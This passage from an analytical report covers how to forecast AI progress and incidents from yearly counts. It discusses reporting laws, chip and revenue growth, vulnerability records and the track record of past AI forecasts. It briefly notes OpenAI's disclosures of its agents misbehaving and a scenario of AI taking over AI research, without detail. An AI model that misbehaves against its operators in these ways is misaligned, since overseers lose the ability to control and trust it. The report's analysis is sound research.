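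California's first report will have no earlier total for comparison, so no yearly change can be calculated until the second report, a year later. Even then, each report will cover the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous report, and some of these may not have happened that year. If the office fell behind in 2026 and caught up in 2027, the count would rise without any change in what companies reported.

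Adding the state totals together could also count an incident more than once, because a single serious incident could lead to reports in California, New York and Illinois. The published totals are anonymised, so outsiders could not identify the duplicates.

A later rule could also make a count fall. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if that rule doesn't require reports to the state. If developers switched to such a rule, California's total could drop sharply even if the number of incidents stayed the same. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, so its count would be less affected.

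Reporting duties may also change what companies do. A developer might prevent more incidents to avoid having to report them, which would be a process change. Since the California deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, another developer might monitor its models less closely and discover fewer. Both responses would lower the count, and a reader could not tell from the yearly totals which had occurred.

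Voluntary disclosure may affect the public databases sooner than the laws do. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Earlier years have no comparable source. If the AI Incident Database gave each case its own entry, the 19 would equal 13% of the entries it added from May to July.

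These cases are useful evidence about how agents fail, but they are hard to use in a trend. OpenAI decides what to publish and could stop at any time, as with its loss record. In a comparison between companies, OpenAI would also look worse for being open, since a developer that published nothing could have had just as many incidents. Forecasters can avoid both problems by keeping company disclosures in a separate series.

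### What happened when Australia made reporting compulsory

Australia's public totals for data breaches show how much a count can change when reporting becomes mandatory. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, received 107 voluntary breach reports in the year to June 2016 and 114 the next year. In February 2018 Australia began requiring organisations to report breaches likely to cause serious harm. From April 2018 to March 2019 the regulator received 964 reports under the new law, about 8.5 times as many as in the last full year before the change.

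Breaches almost certainly did not become eight times as common in less than two years. If they had kept growing at the 7% a year seen in the voluntary reports, they would have increased by only about 13% between the two periods. The remaining factor of 7.5 would come from the change in recording. Even if the new law captured every breach, the voluntary system would then have captured only about 13% of breaches.

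The increase was also a jump rather than a new trend. In 2020 the regulator received just over 1,000 reports. An analog-year forecast made in 2017 would have missed the jump, and a later forecast that assumed the same gain every year would have predicted more than 8,000 reports for the year after the jump.

The new AI laws are unlikely to cause a jump of this kind in the press-based counts, because their definitions are narrow and the reports are confidential. Australia's experience is more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which will eventually cover many more organisations. Even under those rules, the public would notice a jump only if the authorities published the number of reports.

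### Adjusting the counts

When the date of a new rule is known, a forecaster can allow for a step at that date:

ln N(t) = a + bt + cD(t).

A change in reporting rules can be modelled as a step in the equation log N(t) = a + bt + cD(t), where N(t) is the count in year t, b is the underlying yearly growth in logarithms, and D(t) is 0 before the new rule and 1 afterwards. The rule multiplies the count by e^c. Suppose the yearly counts are 100, 130, 169, 439 and 571, and a new rule starts in the fourth year. A straight line fitted to the logarithms without the step cD(t) gives growth of 60% a year. Including the step gives the correct figure of 30% and shows that the rule doubled the count.

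The date of the step comes from the law rather than the data, so the ordinary threshold for a Chow test applies. But estimating growth in the later years requires at least two counts after the rule takes effect, because the step will fit a single count of any size perfectly. New York's and Illinois's laws start on the same day, so it would be impossible to tell which law caused a step in January 2027. If companies take several years to comply fully, the count will climb gradually, and a growth rate estimated with a single step will include part of the change in recording.

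Counting the same year under both the old and new rules gives a more direct correction. If editors find 200 incidents under the old rules and 320 under the new ones, the new rules record 1.6 times as many. Multiplying the earlier counts by 1.6 makes them comparable with the later ones, as long as the ratio was about the same in the earlier years. METR did something similar for time horizons when it ran 14 models on both versions of its test. The OECD's reclassification of old news also follows this approach, but it cannot recover incidents the press never covered.

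Two overlapping lists can even provide an estimate of the incidents that neither contains. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m of them, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

For example, if a press database had 100 incidents of a certain kind, a regulator had 60, and 20 were on both lists, the press database would have found 20 of the regulator's 60. Its p would be about a third, and the total would be about 300. This assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents tend to attract both reporters and regulators, which makes the estimated total too low. Outsiders cannot match anonymised state totals to press reports, but state officials could do so and publish the estimate.

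A fixed panel of sources is easier for outsiders to build. The AI Incident Database shows how many reports come from each publication, so a forecaster could choose outlets that have contributed throughout the period. Counting only incidents that these outlets reported would remove most of the effect of a new research project like the one on Kosovo. Some recording changes would remain, because the outlets may assign more reporters to AI and may cover cases that OpenAI publishes.

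The panel should also allow the same amount of time for each year's incidents to be added. A forecaster could count only the incidents that entered the database within six months of happening. Without such a limit, there would have been more time for late additions to older years, and the most recent increase would look too small. The database records the time from each incident to its first press report, which can help with choosing the limit, although editors may take longer to add the case.

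Comparing only severe events limits how much better recording can raise the count. If the record already includes 90% of severe events, complete recording would raise the count by only 11%, whereas a record that includes only 10% of events could grow tenfold. Severity has to be measured by the harm that occurred. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* puts 26% of reported incidents in the EU's high-risk class, but that class is based on what a system is used for and includes cases with little harm.

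Severe events can still go unrecorded if AI's part in them is unclear, as the three-year delay in adding the earthquake case shows. They are also rare, so chance has a large effect on yearly totals. Suppose a record has four severe incidents in one year and eight in the next. If the risk was the same in both years and the incidents were independent, at least eight of the 12 would still fall in the second year about 19% of the time.

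## Chips, revenue and AI-found software flaws as deployment grows

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, forecasters need to know how much people use AI. They usually have to rely on substitutes, such as the computing power of the chips companies have bought or the money customers spend. Both have multiplied year after year, but not at a steady pace.

### Chip sales and the capacity to run agents

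Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's new H100 chip led a surge in capacity after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

In January 2026, Epoch AI gave a single growth rate for sales of 3.3x a year since 2022. That is close to the average of one year at 6x and two at 2.5x, so it combines a surge with a slower period. Two more years at 3.3x would multiply sales by 10.9, while two at 2.5x, the rate since 2024, would multiply them by 6.3.

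Epoch AI's data began to cover more companies at about the same time as the growth rate changed. Its estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In the January 2026 data, those last three supplied about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. The total computing power sold rose 73% from the previous quarter with them included, but 30% for Nvidia and Google alone. Measuring growth separately before and after the start of 2024 avoids counting the addition of these three companies as growth.

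Growth may have slowed again since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the evidence is not statistically significant and suggest that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter. Sales can also jump when a new chip arrives. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and twice as much computing power.

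The capacity to run AI agents has grown much faster than chip sales. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all chips sold to date, whereas the 2.5-fold growth is in new sales.

The total sold to date responds slowly when sales growth changes. Suppose yearly sales are 1, 6, 15, 37.5 and 93.75 units, growing sixfold once and 2.5-fold each year after that. The total is then 1, 7, 22, 59.5 and 153.25 units, so it grows 7.0x, 3.1x, 2.7x and 2.6x. This lag is enough to explain the difference between 2.5x and 2.6x.

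The rest of the gap comes from better chips. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the earlier text from memory. Memory speed and the links between chips therefore often limit an agent more than arithmetic does. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for these features.

Total computing power grew 2.6-fold and agent capacity grew 4.6-fold. If all the old chips stayed in use, the new ones added 1.6 units of computing power and 3.6 units of agent capacity for every unit of each that existed before. The new chips therefore supplied about 2.25 times as much agent capacity per unit of computing power as the old ones. If the following year's chips were no better, and total computing power grew 2.6-fold again, agent capacity would grow threefold instead of 4.6-fold. Epoch expects the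 pace to slow.

The choice between these measures can reverse a conclusion about safety. If incidents involving agents tripled over the year, incidents per unit of computing power rose 15%, but incidents per unit of agent capacity fell 35%. Agent capacity suits such incidents better, but it measures only potential use, because companies also use chips to train models and run experiments.

Global supply also limits how long the leading developers can sustain their growth. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so these developers can still grow by taking a larger share. But a group that started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grew 4.5-fold a year, while the world total grew 2.6-fold, would need 104% of that total after three years. Epoch argues that the overall build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, although AI capital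 spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Repeating Anthropic's revenue growth

Revenue shows how much customers are willing to pay for AI. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third.

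The forecast for the third quarter of 2027 depends almost entirely on which of these changes the forecaster repeats.

| Assumption | Revenue in the third quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Revenue multiplies by 12.1 again over the year | $206 billion |
| Revenue grows 47% every quarter | $79 billion |
| Revenue rises by $5.4 billion every quarter, as in the latest one | $39 billion |
| Quarterly growth keeps falling in the same proportion | $23 billion |

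The last row uses logarithmic growth, which was 43% as large in the third quarter as in the second. All four forecasts start from the same filing, but the highest is nine times the lowest.

The drop in quarterly growth from 144% to 47% is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. The percentages imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth averaged about 84% a quarter over the two quarters ending in early 2026 and 89% over the next two. If some large customers had signed up in June instead of July, the second quarter would look unusually strong and the third unusually weak, even if the underlying pace hadn't changed.

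A better reason to doubt the highest forecast is the computing power it would require. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the bill will reach about $40 billion a year later. Revenue of $206 billion would then be about $5.20 per dollar of this spending, compared with $1.70 now, while revenue of $79 billion would be about $2 per dollar.

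Anthropic could increase revenue faster than spending by raising prices, running its models more cheaply, or moving computing power from research to serving customers. It uses less than a third of its computing power to serve customers, so moving more could make a large difference for a year or two, but not indefinitely.

Price changes also make revenue an unreliable measure of exposure. If the average price of a task halves while customers run three times as many tasks, revenue rises by only 50%. Incidents per dollar of revenue would then double even if the risk per task stayed the same.

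### METR's records of discoveries

As AI is deployed more widely, it can also produce some of the things counted in yearly records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for this effect in public records of software flaws, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms. It compares the slopes before and after a possible breakpoint in January 2026, without a formal test. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

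The clearest change was in software flaws. The table shows the number of CVEs, which are entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with the 2026 figures scaled up to a full year.

| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3x | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9x | 18 |
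| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8x | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5x | 26 |

AI credits account for much of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source projects, but for little of it at Firefox and Microsoft. Some researchers may have used AI without saying so. Others may have searched harder by conventional means because they feared that attackers would use AI. The credits are also imprecise, since 14 of the 15 at cURL name an AI security employer rather than a method.

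Scaling up Microsoft's count for the first seven months gives a forecast of about 3,150 flaws for the year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports more than 1,400 fixes in October alone. If the two sources count in the same way, October's fixes and the total to 11 August together already exceed that forecast. Microsoft's flaws enter the record when the company fixes and discloses them, so the dates partly reflect its repair schedule.

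The evidence from mathematics is weaker. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In 2026, mathematicians and AI models had solved two more and half of a third by mid-August. Even if the half counts as a full solution, there would be about an 11% chance of at least three solutions in that period at a steady rate.

A longer list, of problems posed by Paul Erdős, shows faster progress in 2024 and again in 2026. But METR dated each solution by the year of the paper the list cites, against the advice of the list's maintainer, and has no good explanation for the 2024 increase.

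METR found the most famous lists too sparse to show a trend. Later, in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on David Hilbert's list of 1900, Stephen Smale's list of 1998 and the Millennium Prize list of 2000. A forecaster who added the lists together would count that proof three times.

None of seven records of algorithmic improvement showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish provides one of the best tests because an outside group plays each new version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace in 2026. The record for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, covers only four annual releases, from 2022 to 2025, so it can't show a change in January 2026.

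METR was surprised by the lack of acceleration because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple, cheap AI method improved the best known result on every optimisation problem they tried. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic also limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier model development, which could slow outsiders working on related problems.

### More papers under a new limit

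METR also used mathematics paper submissions as a rough indicator of activity. Combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Authors may also have become more willing to acknowledge AI, so its use could have grown more slowly than the share of papers acknowledging it.

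More papers do not necessarily mean faster discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no sign that papers contained more figures, tables or formal results than before, and no reduction in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022. The number of papers grew fastest in the artificial intelligence category, which suggests that one of the main effects of language models on academic research has been more research about language models.

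On 1 October 2026 the preprint server limited each submitter to two papers a month. It announced the rule in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators had seen more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions then rose 4.4% to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

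Submissions increased, but they might have risen further without the limit. The limit applies to each submitter, so the total can still grow if more people submit or co-authors take turns submitting. Forecasters should treat October as the start of a new recording regime. To estimate the limit's effect, they could compare people who often submitted more than two papers a month with those who rarely did, before and after the change.

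### Adjusting for search effort and severity

When only people search for software flaws, the number of searchers usually changes slowly, so a rising count of flaws may be evidence about the software. AI lets companies multiply their search effort within months. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview. A higher count after such an announcement may mainly reflect the extra spending.

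A burst of searching can also use up the flaws that are easiest to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, each unit of effort finds 1% of those that remain, and developers fix the flaws found without adding new ones.

| Year | Effort | Flaws found | Flaws found per unit of effort | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 96 | 9.6 | 904 |
| 2 | 100 | 573 | 5.7 | 331 |
| 3 | 100 | 210 | 2.1 | 121 |
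| 4 | 100 | 77 | 0.8 | 44 |

The count rises sixfold in the second year, although the program is becoming safer. A forecaster who expected another sixfold rise would predict more than 3,400 discoveries in the third year, over three times as many flaws as the program ever had. Real developers keep adding code, and better models can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the fall may be slower or may not happen. Dividing the count by effort would still help show whether searchers were finding more because they searched harder or because they had become better at searching.

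Few organisations publish their search effort. Spending on running models would be a reasonable measure of it, but can change very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows a similarly rapid change in researchers' use of coding agents. A forecaster with only a yearly spending total would miss most of such a change.

Severity is easier to measure, because many databases already rate it. METR found that severe flaws generally increased less than minor ones. The opposite happened at cURL, where flaws rated above low severity rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. The numbers are small, but the extra reports were not all trivial. Of the 15 flaws credited to AI, 12 had a low rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

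Counting only the flaws that attackers exploit gives a closer measure of actual harm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

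According to VulnCheck figures quoted by METR, newly exploited flaws rose only 10% in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, while all recorded flaws rose 45%. Attackers often begin using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so a count of newly exploited flaws includes many old ones and responds slowly to a surge in discoveries. To compare years fairly, an analyst could count how many of the flaws disclosed in each year were exploited within 12 months of disclosure.

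Surveys of victims are a check that does not depend on how many flaws researchers find. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short period, and a survey of individuals would miss many attacks on companies.

Testers can measure improvement in the models themselves by keeping the task the same and recording the cost of completing it. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If a later model could do the same for $100 each, the cost of this kind of attack would have fallen by 90%, regardless of how many attacks people had carried out.

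## How published forecasts based on past years turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have published predictions of AI progress for specific dates, some through contests and surveys and others individually. Many based their predictions on recent yearly gains, and enough outcomes are now known to show where that approach worked and where it failed.

### Mathematics benchmarks from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created the mathematics benchmark MATH, began a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best score on four benchmarks would be each June through 2025. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual score was 50.3%, which they had not expected until 2025. On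 MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

The forecasters had almost no past gains to work from. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that MATH results had been published for only two models by then, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The reader suggested comparing MATH with other benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a language test on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. MATH scores rose in almost exactly the same way, although the reader chose the example after seeing the MATH result.

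The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model specialised in mathematics, on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecast of 12.7% too high. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than predicted for recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower for classifying images altered to fool the model.

Forecasts for the following year were much better. In July 2022, after Minerva's score was known, Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. A comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives the crowd's median forecast for MMLU as 83%, while GPT-4 reached 86.4%.

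Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. The median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. Most of the improvements Steinhardt had written down in advance happened, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them domain experts and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcome on MATH a probability of 9.3%, and experts had given it 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for the reading test QuALITY. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July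 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

Steinhardt attributes part of the superforecasters' error to their failure to predict Minerva's result, which left their first-round 95th percentile for MATH at only 55%. Some of the experts may have heard about that result in time for their forecasts.

The same participants expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so this result is only weak evidence of how well trend extrapolation works for AI benchmarks.

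### A survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI in 2025. The table uses the median forecasts and the actual results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column divides the predicted gain by the actual gain, using logarithms for revenue, so a figure below 100% means the forecast was too low.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result | Predicted gain / actual gain |
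|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |
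| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | about 700% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after the announcement already knew of more than half of the year's gain. Ajeya Cotra answered a week before it. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which Cotra's forecast was too low. Cotra overestimated the others and still finished third.

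Some respondents did not extrapolate Cybench's past trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on it. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to keep rising quickly until they neared the ceiling, but progress slowed well before that.

The revenue forecast started from too low a figure and underestimated growth. The starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct start. The outdated figure explains about half of the error, measured in logarithms. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many respondents extrapolated two- to threefold growth and revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

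### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

As of 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra noted that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

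By early March Cotra thought this forecast was much too low, partly because of METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra added in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

So far the result lies between the two forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of roughly 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 doublings below 100 hours. METR has changed its tasks, and a later model could still have a longer horizon before the year ends. But the January forecast gave too much weight to a six-year average even though the faster trend had already lasted two years, and the correction may have relied too much on one very uncertain measurement.

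Cotra also forecast an ECI score of 169, almost exactly the January record of 154 plus one year of growth at the recent pace of 15.5 points. The record had reached 174 by November. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised December revenue was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Anthropic alone would reach $100 billion if its quarterly revenue grew another 47% by the fourth quarter, so the total will probably fall between the median and the 80th percentile.

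Cotra's ten predictions about specific tasks relied more on judgment than on trends. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August and estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress was furthest ahead of the predictions in mathematics and roughly matched them in logistics, such as organising a wedding. Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

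Early in 2026 another forecaster expected the faster time-horizon trend to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase reinforcement learning faster than total compute. In the plotted scenario, the doubling time rose from 3.5 months back to seven by the end of 2026. If it rose steadily, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 5.2 over the year, from Opus 4.5's revised 5.3 hours to about 27 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already longer than that. The forecast looks wrong for 2026, though only by about half a doubling, and it is too early to judge the part about 2027.

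### Forecasts that expected too much

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that had once seemed reasonably compelling to him. If they had been right, time horizons might have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached about 2.3 hours. The arguments assumed a break from past trends, in which companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get large training runs to work well. Companies did scale up, but there was no very large jump in progress. Time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, so a forecast based on the average of past years would have underestimated progress.

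The best-known forecast of acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75% as more data arrived. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was well behind the scenario, which predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

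The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on pace, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The most consequential prediction, about how much AI would boost software research, did worst. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, the group estimated the boost at only 17% of the scenario's figure, though company revenue has since exceeded what the scenario predicted.

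Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated when the takeoff would happen if later years ran at 65% of the predicted pace, as 2025 had. This moved it from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then began moving earlier in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

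In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in August. They wrote that time horizons were a weak basis for the forecast because nobody knows what horizon such an AI would need. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, by estimating how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after another.

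On 10 November the group made a much larger change. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This means an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

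Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

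| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

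The methods give broadly similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Most extend a recent trend, and several depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own reports. If Anthropic's overall speed-up is closer to 1.3, the low end of METR's plausible range, several of these dates will move later together.

Others changed their dates at about the same time. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar changes in response to METR's report, including by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because so many people were reacting to one report, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

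In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people updated too quickly. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then gave more weight to the growth in research compute. Tadepalli also objects to the last step of the forecast, because METR studied AI research and its findings do not show how quickly an AI that excels there would master other fields, where data may be much harder to collect. This objection is stronger against the forecast about virtually all tasks than against the one about AI research.

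### What the errors have in common

The errors depended more on whether the trend broke during the forecast period than on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The worst benchmark miss was on MATH, where forecasters looking less than a year ahead predicted only 13% of the actual gain. Minerva's jump came at the end of the first contest year, o3 arrived a week after Cotra's 2025 forecasts, and the AI Futures Project's model assigned a low probability to the speed-up that METR reported in 2026. Several forecasters did well when the past data already included the jump, as with MATH and MMLU in 2023.

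This explanation can become circular if a forecaster calls every large miss a break. Minerva and o3 are fairly safe examples of breaks because people can identify them without looking at the forecasts. The 2026 speed-up is a less certain example. Expecting a break can also make forecasts too high, as happened with Greenblatt's fast scenario and the early *AI 2027* figures for SWE-bench.

Forecast errors also varied with the type of quantity. Forecasters tended to underestimate revenue and time horizons, which grow exponentially, when they used an average growth rate from slower years. Forecasts of benchmark scores missed in both directions, partly because a score cannot rise above 100%. Forecasts of public concern were much too high, which suggests that forecasters often overestimate outcomes that depend on how society responds.

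### Famous misses and complete sets

A list of well-known failures would make forecasting from past years look less reliable than it is. Suppose 50 forecasters each predict that the next gain in a different record will fall within the range of its last four gains. Even if the distribution of gains stays the same, about ten results will be above the range and ten below. A writer who collected only the ten above the range would conclude that forecasters always underestimate progress.

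Results are more mixed in sets that include every question. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. That analysis predates most of the surprises described here. In the 2025 survey, five of the seven medians were too low and two were too high. If each median were equally likely to miss in either direction, at least five would be too low 23% of the time. This calculation assumes the misses are independent, but misses on related benchmarks are not.

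The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades all of its predictions. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Grading all of them avoids selecting misses after the fact, but the tally does not separate predictions that were too fast from those that were too slow. The same people also choose what to predict and grade the results.

The choice of questions can also make surprises in one direction more likely. Organisers often pick new benchmarks because current models do badly on them. When the best score is 6.9%, as it was on MATH, a forecast of little or no rise can be 90 points too low but only a few points too high.

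## Correcting a forecast when the process has changed

A forecaster who thinks past data have become a poor guide can discard some of them, reweight them, adjust for recent errors or widen the forecast range. Each correction makes the forecast worse if nothing has changed, so corrected forecasts should be compared with one that assumes no break.

### The forecast without a break

The simplest forecast from past years treats the record as a random walk with drift. Each year's gain is a fixed average, called the drift, plus an independent random shock with variance σ². The forecaster estimates the drift as the mean of the last m gains and adds it to the latest value once for each year ahead.

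After τ years, τ shocks have accumulated, and they contribute τσ² to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m, and any mistake in it recurs every year, which contributes τ²σ²/m. The total is

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With four past gains, the variance of the forecast error is 1.25σ² one year ahead and 8σ² four years ahead. Half of the four-year variance comes from not knowing the drift. With 59 past gains, the four-year variance would be only 4.3σ².

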